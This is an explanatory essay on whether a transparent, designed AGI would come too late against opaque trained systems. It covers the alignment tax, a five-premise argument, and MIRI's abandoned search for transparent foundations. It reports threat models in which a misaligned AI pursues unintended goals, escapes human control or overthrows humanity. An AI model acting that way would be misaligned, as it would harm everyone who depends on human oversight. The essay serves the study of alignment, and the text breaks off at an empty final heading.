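# Whether a transparent AGI would come too late: the competitiveness penalty and the first-mover problem

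## The argument that a transparent AGI would come too late

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to do what its developers intend, even when it can find strategies they never thought of. Some researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, held that developers could align an AGI only if they knew what every part of it was doing, and hoped that the first AGI would be this transparent. The main objection to this plan is that understanding every part is slow, and other developers may reach AGI first with systems that nobody understands.

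### Trained systems and designed ones

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, the weights, often billions of them. In a language model, text goes in and the arithmetic yields a probability for each possible next word. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless, and developers improve them by gradient descent. Software compares the prediction with the word that really came next and computes an error E, which is large if the true word got a low probability. Calculus then gives the slope ∂E/∂w for every weight w, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight grew a little. Each weight takes a small step against its slope:

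w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is the step size. The software repeats this over the whole body of training text.

No one decides what a given weight is for. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers choose the rules of training and the behaviour emerges from them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, borrows a colleague's phrase and calls such systems grown more than built. Developers can even choose an architecture without fully understanding why it works. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI point out in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* that the inventors of one component of language models could not explain why it worked and credited "divine benevolence".

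A route planner shows the contrast on a small scale. To write one by hand, a programmer stores a city's intersections, streets and street lengths in a table and adds a search procedure. Starting from the origin, the search repeatedly takes the nearest intersection it hasn't yet processed, calculates the distance through it to each neighbouring intersection, and records any distance shorter than the one already found. When it reaches the destination, it has the shortest route. Every number in the program is a street length or a distance found so far. The programmer can prove that the answer is right, and if the city closes a street, the program can be updated by deleting an entry from the table.

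In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to plan routes through Manhattan. They generated routes between pickup and drop-off points from taxi records and wrote each one as an origin, a destination and a string of compass turns. The networks learned to predict the next turn without ever receiving a map. The network trained on shortest routes used 89.3 million weights for 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and 97% of its routes for trips it had not seen were the shortest possible. But when the researchers forced detours by replacing about one turn in a hundred with a different legal turn, only about two-thirds of the routes stayed valid. When they replaced one turn in ten, fewer than a tenth did, whereas the hand-written search handles all of these cases.

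The reason the trained planners failed was harder to establish. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' outputs, found streets running in physically impossible directions, and concluded that the networhad come nowhere near learning the real map. Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of one of these planners, a larger network trained on random walks through the city, and concluded that it had learned the map. They could read off the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. But the network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when a ride has gone on for long and the goal is still far off, the signal for the true position weakens. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the network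 directs the taxi down a street that does not exist. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

For the planner trained on shortest routes, the same probe could reliably locate the taxi at only 12.7% of intersections. So this network mostly lacks a map, while the other has a good one that it sometimes uses incorrectly. Both had scored nearly perfectly on ordinary trips, so this difference didn't show up in their scores.

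These planners are small examples of an *opaque learned system*, a neural network whose developers do not understand the workings it acquired through training. A *transparent design* is a system built so that its developers can say what problem each part solves and why the parts are safe together. Interpretability, the kind of work Beckmann and colleagues did, tries to work out how an already trained network computes its outputs.

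"Transparent" can be read strictly or more loosely. Yudkowsky and Soares set the strict standard in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their model is IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whose engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky had accepted a looser standard in an October 2013 discussion, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. He was willing to put a statistically trained vision module into a safe AGI, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the module made no policy decisions. The worry was about parts that choose actions, above all actions by which the system modifies itself. On this looser reading, some weights may stay mysterious as long as the developers know what the part containing them can and cannot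 affect.

### Performance, cost and date

A transparent design's *competitiveness penalty* is what it gives up against an opaque rival. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) separates three senses of "competitive". A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run than they do, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as its rivals are, or not much later.

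In route planning, a trained system performed better than a hand-tuned one but cost more to build and came later. The Google paper *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares two ways of deciding which route a driver would want. In the older one, people had tuned penalties by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads and added them to the predicted travel time. In the newer one, a model with 360 million parameters learned a score for each stretch of road from about 110 million recorded trips. Worldwide, the hand-tuned version picked exactly the route the driver took 42.8% of the time, and the trained version 49.6%. Training took 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, or the equivalent spread over many, and it started from the hand-tuned penalties, which therefore had to exist already.

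They also kept part of the old design. The learned scores go into a database, and an ordinary graph search finds the best route, because running a learned planner for every turn of every request would have taken too much computation.

The opaque system can also come first. As Vafa and colleagues note, a network trained on trips could in principle give directions in a city that nobody had mapped. A company with plenty of trip records and no map might have such a planner working while its competitor was still surveying streets, though the planner would perform worse than the competitor's map-based one whenever a road closed.

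The kind of competitiveness that matters most depends on the contest. Kokotajlo sketches three futures for AGI as illustrations, not forecasts. In the first, a system that passes a certain level of ability improves so fast that its owner gains control of the future, so a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In the second, billions of AGI agents take over the world economy across several decades without any single owner dominating, so cost and performance matter and the date hardly does. In the third, powerful factions struggle for nearly a decade, and having the most capable AI advisers matters much more than having cheap ones.

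The argument is mainly about when a transparent AGI would arrive, but the other penalties can also delay it. If a transparent system needs several times as much computation to reach the same ability, its developers must either outspend their rivals by that factor or wait until computation gets cheaper.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

Alignment researchers use a wider term, the *alignment tax*, for everything developers give up by building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. The entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, lists money, developer time, extra computation and lost performance, which is close to Kokotajlo's division. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the point where aligning a system makes it useless and the choice is between unaligned AI and none. The competitiveness penalty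 of transparency is one possible part of the tax. Someone who thinks developers can align an opaque system by other means would expect the tax to come from those means instead.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to pay it, which means that companies or governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, this can involve persuading single actors or arranging coordination so that whole groups can pay. The other is to reduce the tax, either by speeding up work on algorithms that people already know how to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

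### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI can be trusted only if it is transparent.
2. A transparent AGI takes longer or costs more than an opaque one.
3. Other developers will scale opaque systems without waiting.
4. The first opaque AGI would be catastrophic or would settle the outcome.
5. Nobody can hold the others back for as long as the delay.

Therefore a transparent AGI, however good, would come too late to help. Take away any one premise and the conclusion no longer follows.

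Without premise 1, it would not matter much if a transparent AGI came years late or never, because developers could build an opaque one that they trusted on other grounds. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky argued for premise 1, or something close to it, saying that a project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the ground up. Two other participants doubted this. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought that the more technical work had been done on safety, the later in the process developers could add it. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was sceptical that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained perceptual modules that nobody understood. Anyone who proposes to make opaque systems trustworthy by testing, training or monitoring is also disputing this premise.

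If premise 2 were false, transparency would cause no delay, and even a careless developer could just as well build the transparent system. Luke Muehlhauser, then running MIRI, granted the premise in the same conversation, guessing that the fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that general methods using ever more computation beat methods built on human knowledge, also supports the premise. The replies to the premise are technical and amount to Christiano's second response, reducing the tax. For instance, OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero so that people could trace how the models did simple tasks. The company concedes that ordinary dense networks are more efficient.

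Premise 3 is that rival developers will reach AGI by scaling their systems, which means training them with more computation and more data. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described the hypothesis that scaling alone makes fairly simple algorithms better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. If scaling stalled short of AGI, or if the developers able to do it chose to stop, a careful project could take as long as it needed. A critic can therefore challenge the premise with evidence about the technology or about what developers want.

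Premise 4, which makes coming second a defeat, has two parts. The first is that the outcome would be catastrophic, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they believe that humans would by default lose control of superhuman AI. The second part, the first-mover problem, requires only that the first owner gains a decisive advantage, as in Kokotajlo's 100-day example, even if the AI is not misaligned. If neither part held, people could live with opaque AGI for a while and replace it once something better was ready. Critics of this premise argue that AI will advance gradually, that power will stay spread out, or that a misaligned system would fail. A reviewer of the book for Lawfare considers it an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

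Premise 5 depends on two lengths of time. The *delay*, D, is the time between the first opaque AGI and the first transparent one if developers pursue both at once. The *lead*, L, is how long a careful project is ahead of its nearest less careful rival. If the lead is longer than the delay, the careful project can take the transparent route and still finish first. Otherwise, somebody has to hold the rivals back for D − L. With a delay of four years and a lead of one (both figures invented), that is three years.

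Amodei also proposes using a lead to gain time, though for interpretability rather than for a transparent design. He estimates that well-enforced export controls on chips could put the United States and its allies one or two years ahead of China, and they could then use part of that lead to work on understanding their systems. If both sides reached powerful AI at the same time, he expects that competition between them would rule out almost any slowdown. Replies to premise 5 involve seeking a longer lead, or an agreement or law that makes the rivals wait. They fall under Christiano's first response, paying the tax.

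The premises are not independent, because work aimed at premise 2 could make premise 5 false. If a technical advance cut the delay from four years to two, premise 2 would still be true, since transparency would still cause a delay. But with the same one-year lead, an agreement would have to last one year instead of three.

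## How MIRI bet on transparent foundations and gave up

MIRI published its fullest case for a transparent AGI in a fundraising appeal, its strategy update of December 2017. Its staff imagined that the future had gone well, asked what would most likely have come just before, and repeated the question until they reached something people could start on that year. This gave them a chain of eight steps, with the demand for transparency in the last two.

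### The 2017 chain

Step 1 was a good long-run future for all sentient beings. Nobody could say with much confidence what that involved, so humanity would need a stable period to work it out without rushing (step 2). That period could not begin until the "acute risk period", when a badly built AGI might destroy everything, had ended (step 3). Ending it would require some powerful new technology (step 4), which MIRI thought would most likely come from an AGI working on a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks (step 5). Step 6 was to build that AGI, aligned and with only the abilities the tasks required, since every further ability would make alignment harder.

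Some readers took the chain for MIRI's own plan. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. MIRI wanted to clear up its own confusion about step 8 so that the future developers of AGI would be in a better position to choose.

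Step 7a requires a technological edge, held by a project that MIRI would call "strategically adequate". Such a project has tight security, keeps its research to itself, gives alignment heavy priority and has what MIRI called trustworthy command. Bensinger explained this as a chain of command that fully understands the danger, in which non-technical managers can't interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abort. The project's lead over its competitors must be large enough for it to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the criteria.

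In step 7b, MIRI asked for a transparent design, or "a strong white-boxed system understanding" (a white box is a system whose inner workings are open to view). Before they start building the AGI, developers should know how it will break a problem up, what kind of problem each part will work on and how the parts will interact. They should be able to state and check every assumption behind their account of its safety, and should change the system only in ways that keep such an account possible. MIRI compared this with secure software, whose builders can explain simply why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. The account had to cover all the "AGI-grade computation" in the system. That qualifier seems to leave room for the sort of mysterious vision module that Yudkowsky had been willing to accept in 2013, as long as the powerful reasoning happens elsewhere.

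A reader asked Bensinger whether a project with an unsolved safety problem could run its AGI at a scale too small for the problem to appear. Bensinger answered that a team relying heavily on this would probably be in a really bad state, and that the workable approach seemed to be building a system that doesn't search for solutions to problems its developers don't want solved. Developers could hardly confirm this without knowing what the system's parts are searching for.

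Step 8 is to get leading researchers and developers to steer towards designs that are fairly easy to understand and align, early enough that the first AGIs use them. MIRI called this step critical because it did not expect that most approaches to AGI could be aligned afterwards "without long, multi-year delays".

This is already the worry about lateness. If a careful project reaches AGI first with an opaque system, its lead must last for the years it takes to make that system safe or build an understandable one. That was a lot to expect of a project that did not yet exist. Step 8 would make the lead less important by having researchers find out beforehand which designs people can understand, so that most of the delay is over by the time the race gets close. And if all the front-runners adopt such designs, no rival with an opaque system will be close enough to worry about.

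In 2017, Soares compared early design mistakes in AGI to a choice programmers made in the early 1970s, when they had the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. The choice looked minor, but decades later it was still a major source of security holes. Soares thought an AGI project could make mistakes that looked just as small early on and end up with a system that was extremely hard to align. One of the two failures Soares considered most likely for a safety-conscious team was that it would see plainly that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

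MIRI had less of an answer to why developers who did not share its worries would choose the understandable approach. It hoped to make that approach feasible and to pass its insights on to leading groups, with whom it was mostly on good terms.

### A funder's doubts

MIRI's own work towards step 8 had so far been mathematical. In its agent foundations programme, which dates from a 2014 research agenda, researchers asked how an ideal reasoner should work, including what probability it should give to a mathematical statement it hasn't had time to prove, and how it should make decisions that other agents can predict. MIRI hoped that developers with a sound theory of reasoning would be able to tell what their own systems were doing.

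The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was funding MIRI, had strong reservations. In 2017 the head of its technical AI safety work estimated that, if little other alignment research took place, the theory once mature had about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI became possible. The estimate fell to about 10% after accounting for alternative research. Nobody at Open Philanthropy had found a case where a complete theory of this type had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The theory also had few strong advocates among AI researchers outside MIRI.

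Some of the doubts were about competitiveness. Methods derived from the theory might be too inefficient for any practical system, although Open Philanthropy had gathered no evidence on this. The theory also looked less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would probably resemble the machine learning of 2017. Open Philanthropy's safety lead preferred to train systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, and thought there was about a 75% chance that such alternatives were more promising. Anyone who takes that view disputes premise 1, that only a transparent AGI can be trusted.

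Even at a 10% chance, Open Philanthropy wanted some of the work to continue. Soares replied that researchers often need basic theory to know which formal tools suit a problem, and gave the use of Bayesian probability in machine learning as an example. By then, MIRI was adding a different kind of research that involved more programming.

### A replacement for gradient descent

MIRI's *2018 Update* described the new directions, which grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. The most ambitious was to seek "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start for transparency and alignment. Optimization here means searching for whatever scores best on some measure, as gradient descent searches for good weights.

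MIRI objected to gradient descent because a low error does not determine what goal the trained system pursues. It argued from evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes but produced brains with goals that had only correlated with reproduction in the past. People now pursue some of those goals by eating ice cream and using birth control. A network that gradient descent has trained into an AGI might likewise pursue something other than its developers' target. According to MIRI, even major progress in making current systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align in practice.

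The replacement was meant to work on as wide a range of problems as gradient descent does, and for some of the same reasons. But MIRI wrote that it was not trying to beat modern machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. The new algorithms also would not be able to tell pictures of cats from other pictures any time soon. In Kokotajlo's terms, MIRI had accepted from the outset that its design would trail on cost, date and performance.

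MIRI also did not want to return to the older tradition of symbolic AI, often called "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI, in which programmers write down facts as symbols and rules for reasoning with them. It wanted to find parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition" while still taking account of the processing that goes on below the level of symbols. The hand-written route planner is therefore a poor example of what MIRI had in mind.

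Outsiders learned little about the new foundations beyond the tools MIRI used. MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and often thought about that code through type theory, a branch of logic that classifies expressions by the kind of thing they stand for. It announced that most of its results would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that they would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them.

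MIRI had several reasons for the secrecy. Insights into how to build an alignable optimizer might also help people build more powerful AI, a danger Soares raised again in 2023. Researchers who worried about this had been holding back ideas before they had finished thinking them through, and they reported thinking more freely in private. MIRI also believed that half-formed ideas would be little use to others and that explaining them took time from research. It expected the policy to make recruitment harder, reduce outside feedback and make it more difficult to show donors that the work was worth supporting.

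### How an uncompetitive design was supposed to matter

A design that is slower to develop and more expensive to run doesn't obviously help if other people are racing to AGI with something better. MIRI's answer was that it hoped mainly to produce concepts of optimization and alignment, rather than a design, and to hand them to whoever was going to build AGI. It called this aim "deconfusion", which meant making it possible to think about a topic without constantly slipping into nonsense. For example, a ten-year-old, or a leading mathematician in 1700, would get into trouble if asked what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Since Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century, an ordinary student can learn to avoid the trouble.

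It used interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, to illustrate one way this could work. Ordinary software that takes the square root of 2 returns a single number, slightly off because of rounding. If the input is itself a measurement somewhere between 1.9 and 2.1, software using intervals returns 1.378 and 1.450 and guarantees that the true root lies between them. The method is no faster, and people use it only for the guarantee. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, developers could add them to whatever they were already building. MIRI even acknowledged that the easiest path to an alignable AGI might run through descendants of deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks. In that case nobody would have to win a race with a rival technology, but the leading developers would have to accept some extra burden, and MIRI would publish as widely as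 it could.

The other possibility was that a theory of alignable optimization might open new routes to powerful AI, which might remove some of the competitiveness penalty. Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning in a similar way, even though one can program an image classifier without thinking much about probability. But careless developers could use the new theory too, so MIRI was much less sure that it should publish in this case. One option was to give the findings only to a project with a good security mindset and a commitment to the common good.

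Both possibilities needed time. MIRI observed that if deep learning was already close to producing AGI, its work could do little to influence how AGI came about, and most of that work's value would depend on whether it applied directly to deep-learning systems. Short timelines would therefore remove the chance of a different route to AGI and leave only the interval-arithmetic kind of help. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, but many thought short ones were at least plausible.

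One objection is that this makes the plan depend on a transfer nobody had shown to be possible. Interval arithmetic works because it performs the same operations as ordinary arithmetic while tracking the error. It is much less clear that understanding gained from new foundations, which MIRI chose because gradient descent is opaque, would carry over to a network trained by gradient descent. MIRI conceded that most outsiders would see no practical interest in its results and that, for the time being, the case for their value rested mainly on abstract arguments.

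### "Largely failed"

The leaders gave up the project after three years. In December 2019 they still reported steady progress, though the concrete results disappointed them. In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares wrote that the attempt to develop feasible foundations for alignable AI without gradient descent had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

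Soares did not know why, and named three possible causes: MIRI might have carried the project out badly, the domain might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. Each has different consequences for the argument that a transparent AGI would come too late. If MIRI executed a sound idea badly, a better or larger team might still succeed, and one can infer little about how long a transparent design must take. If the domain is inherently difficult, any team would face a long delay. A flaw in the theory would count against MIRI's foundations but not against other transparent designs. MIRI kept the technical work private, so outsiders cannot examine it to decide between these explanations.

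Soares wrote that part of the reason for losing hope was "a sense that we were moving too slowly", given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed. Because the field worked under a deadline, Soares thought that a group making slow enough progress should switch to a project with a real chance of influencing the first AGIs. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory and were as pessimistic as before about other people's approaches to alignment.

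The deadline was a forecast, since no AGI existed in December 2020 and no rival had overtaken a transparent one, finished or half-finished. In his preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021, Soares put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. On such a forecast, AGI could be decades away or only a few years, so a project that might need decades looks like a poor bet well before anybody has beaten it.

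The record supports only the conclusion that one group tried to develop transparent foundations, got less far than it had hoped, and judged that it wouldn't have time to finish. That is some evidence for premise 2, that transparency takes longer or costs more, but it is weak, partly because the effort was small. In 2017 MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers over two years, and by its own 2025 account, its total spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020. The project never got far enough for anyone to measure a penalty factor, the number of times more computation a transparent system needs to match an opaque one. And because no transparent AGI ever competed with an opaque one, we can't learn from the episode whether the first opaque AGI would settle the outcome, or whether anybody could hold it back.

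In the discussion under MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee wrote that a speculative research push involving many people had yielded "(essentially) nothing" but had been "absolutely the right bet". The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, but probably meant the same project or its last phase.

### Whether MIRI bet against deep learning

Some critics say MIRI made a forecasting error. They say its founders expected AGI to come from something other than neural networks, put their effort there, and lost when deep learning took over. Clara Collier makes part of this case in an Asterisk Magazine review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted by a commenter under the same fundraiser. According to Collier, the AI systems in Yudkowsky's 2008 writings were hand-coded, and Yudkowsky was highly sceptical of neural networks for years before admitting that this had been a mistake. Collier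 complains that the technology then changed completely while MIRI's conclusions did not change at all. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy (2024) says that Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a self-improving "seed AI", mocked neural-network approaches and repeatedly played down the importance of computing power.

Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but was not speaking for Yudkowsky, disagreed. As Sabien understands it, Yudkowsky has always been "fairly agnostic" about how people would reach AGI and what architecture it would have. Yudkowsky offered guesses, some of them wrong, but his case for danger rested on the difficulty of giving any sufficiently powerful system the right goals, not on those guesses. Yudkowsky had argued that alignment would be hard even for a machine whose parts its makers thoroughly understood, and Sabien thinks deep learning made the problem worse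 by removing that understanding.

The commenter who quoted Collier also made the sharpest accusation, that in about 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI (GOFAI) was a likelier route to AGI than deep learning. Another participant replied with a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky had already ruled out GOFAI as a route to general intelligence, however big the computer. The accusation rested mainly on the commenter's memory of old Facebook exchanges. In January 2026 the commenter looked up those exchanges, found that the recollection was wrong on important details, and asked readers to treat it as unreliable.

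Yudkowsky was not quite agnostic about AI methods, though. In an earlier online exchange, a writer speaking for MIRI's side granted that before the deep learning revolution, Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to be very important. He had expected methods that were neither symbolic AI nor neural networks to reach milestones such as mastering the board game Go. The writer also granted that MIRI had bet on finding approaches easier to align than deep learning, but said MIRI had thought the bet was worth making even though it would probably fail.

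These are a forecast and a research bet, and the critics tend to conflate them. The research bet did not require deep learning to fail. MIRI warned in 2018 that humanity could reach AGI by trial and improvement without understanding it, as evolution had reached human intelligence. The speed of recent progress in machine learning alarmed many of its staff. On that view, an alternative became more urgent as deep learning became more likely to succeed. The forecast matters because someone who underestimates neural networks will also overestimate how much time there is to develop a slow alternative, and may start on it too late. MIRI expanded its search for a replacement for gradient descent only in 2017, after neural networks had mastered Go. Whether an earlier start would have changed the result depends on which of Soares's three causes was the real one.

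### From research to a global halt

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, giving small-scale support to its older research and arguing with other people in the field. Until 2023 its leaders had much more hope for a technical solution than for an international agreement, even though they saw little technical progress. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then turned out more capable than some of the leaders had expected. The public and policymakers also took warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders had thought possible, for instance when Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

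MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that the institute's new top priority was public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to "hit the brakes" on advanced AI for a very long time. Its communications strategy of the same year aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

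MIRI had shifted its efforts from premise 2 to premise 5. It had first tried to shorten the delay by working on transparent designs in advance. Now it wanted to make everyone wait, and by 2025 it had drafted a treaty to do so. In Christiano's terms, MIRI went from trying to reduce the alignment tax to trying to get the world to pay it.

MIRI says technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. For 2026, it projected spending $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that includes most of its governance work. It still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter had asked why MIRI wouldn't want to fund work on the problems it thinks need solving, since the benefit of a pause is that you use the extra time for something in particular.

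MIRI's public statements in 2026 continued its campaign for a halt. Its June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), described MIRI's work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks of frontier AI and the need for a global halt. The newsletter did not mention developing a transparent design. Later that year, Aaron Scher wrote a statement that Soares, Yudkowsky and the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, endorsed on MIRI's behalf. That statement also focused on the policy world, which had only recently become aware of a danger MIRI had warned about for over two decades.

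In an interview with Soares, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame describes his book with Yudkowsky as the point at which he gave up on the technical route and proposed a political solution. Soares compares the safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026), he wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI, and researchers to turn to specialised uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

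By early 2024, MIRI's best-known researchers, Soares and Yudkowsky, both thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and to let the resulting smarter people work out alignment. So they don't seem to want a halt mainly to let a transparent design catch up. Enhancing human intelligence first would require a much longer halt than the few years by which a transparent AGI might trail an opaque one.

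## Whether a designed AGI would be transparent

Suppose MIRI's search for new foundations had succeeded and somebody had designed an AGI based on them. Several AI safety writers think its developers would still find it about as hard to interpret as a neural network. If they are right, there may be little point in waiting for a designed AGI, even if other developers agreed to wait too.

### Four properties that come apart

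The hand-written route planner is reassuring for four reasons. People wrote it, its parts have names such as "street length", and people can predict what it will do. They can also check that it is safe by proving in advance that it will never do some specified bad thing, such as sending a car down a street that doesn't exist. Larger systems often have only some of these properties. The verdicts below are rough.

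| System | People wrote it | Parts have names | People can predict it | People can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program of ten million lines | Yes | Yes | In ordinary use | Only some parts |
| Knowledge base with millions of hand-entered rules | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Hardly |
| Small learned decision tree | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large probabilistic model without labels | No | No | Poorly | Hardly |

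In a program of ten million lines, programmers have named nearly every variable, but the names can be wrong. A variable called "passengers on board" no longer holds the number of passengers on board if another part of the program fails to subtract the people who got off. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks many ordinary bugs are mismatches of this kind. He concludes that large human-written programs are hard to interpret too, though the problem is much worse in a system of the same size that an algorithm generated. A researcher who works on probabilistic programs was more optimistic about large software, citing the Unity game engine and Pixar's image renderer. Nobody understands all of either one, but people built them and can learn to extend them.

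Even a tiny program's behavior can be hard to predict. Take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. Whether this procedure always stops is known as the Collatz problem. As of 2025, mathematicians had not proved that it does, although computers had confirmed it for every starting number up to 2^71. A programmer can therefore guarantee that the program stops by accepting only starting numbers below 2^64. Restricting what a program may do can make its behavior checkable even when reading the code is not enough.

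The knowledge base is the old symbolic approach to AI, as in Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense as logical rules. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gives the example that tyres are usually black. Somebody can enter that as a rule, but there are many types of tyre, some aren't black, and black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. Byrnes expects that a program containing all such facts about the world would be so long and complicated as to be basically inscrutable, even though people wrote every line. People could trace an answer back to the rules that produced it, but could not easily foresee which rules would combine in a new situation.

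A small decision tree can be transparent even though nobody writes it. An algorithm learns which yes-or-no questions to ask, for instance about a loan applicant's income and past defaults. If the tree asks three questions per applicant, it has at most eight outcomes, and a bank employee can check them all in a few minutes. If every path asked 30 questions, there would be more than a billion outcomes, too many to check.

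Some researchers try to get this kind of readability for harder problems. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a system that explores an unfamiliar environment without guidance and writes what it learns as a program. The program was good enough to be used to identify better strategies by simulating them. Such research aims for models that people can read, edit and verify, so developers may not have to write a legible system by hand.

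### Names without meaning

In 2022 Wentworth argued that systems based on logic, probability or cause and effect are no more interpretable than deep learning. His main example is the large probabilistic model. The usual example of an interpretable one is a small Bayesian network, which is a diagram with a probability rule at each point. In this network, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations don't use the labels that make the network look easy to understand. Someone could replace "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings and get the same numbers, or use the same network to model how exercise and room temperature affect sleep.

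Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means connecting the symbols inside it to things outside it, and that a label does not establish this connection. People still have to find out whether a node called "tree" reliably represents trees, just as they would with a neuron in a neural network. He suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because its unlabelled numbers don't give anyone the illusion of understanding them.

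Google built a large model of this type, called Rephil, to work out what a text is about. It put "apple pie" under some of the same topics as "chocolate cake" and kept it apart from "apple ipod". An algorithm, rather than people, derived the topics from terabytes of text. Although the model was probabilistic and its nodes stood for concepts, people still had to find out what each concept was.

Critics of Wentworth's argument said it proved too much. If researchers found that a neural network was carrying out a known method of inference on a huge Bayesian network, they would have learned a lot about it, even if they couldn't name a single node. Developers who use a Bayesian network from the start already have that knowledge. They know which operations the system can perform, which leaves less room for dangerous ones. Byrnes accepted Wentworth's point but thought size mattered more than Wentworth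 had allowed. If one method needs 5 unlabelled numbers for a task and another needs 5,000, the smaller model is easier to interpret, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people will probably understand neither.

Another commenter thought that what matters is whether developers optimize each part for a job that people have specified and reason about how the parts fit together, or train the whole system end to end for a final score. The commenter expected that optimizing the parts separately would let developers scale further before running into catastrophic misalignment, though the system might perform much worse.

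Researchers disagree about what "interpretable" means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes models whose workings people can understand from models that only come with an explanation afterwards, and it questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone can follow this with four inputs, but with forty thousand it is hard to say what the model has learned, although the arithmetic is just as simple.

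Many systems are also partly legible. *limits to legibility* gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its search can be written out as a series of board positions, but a neural network estimates how promising each position is, and it is extremely hard to trace those estimates back to the games they came from. People could therefore see part of AlphaGo's reasoning but not the most important part. This is a difficulty for Yudkowsky's looser standard, which allows mysterious modules only where they make no policy decisions, because AlphaGo's neural network largely determines its decisions.

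### Whether the world makes AI opaque

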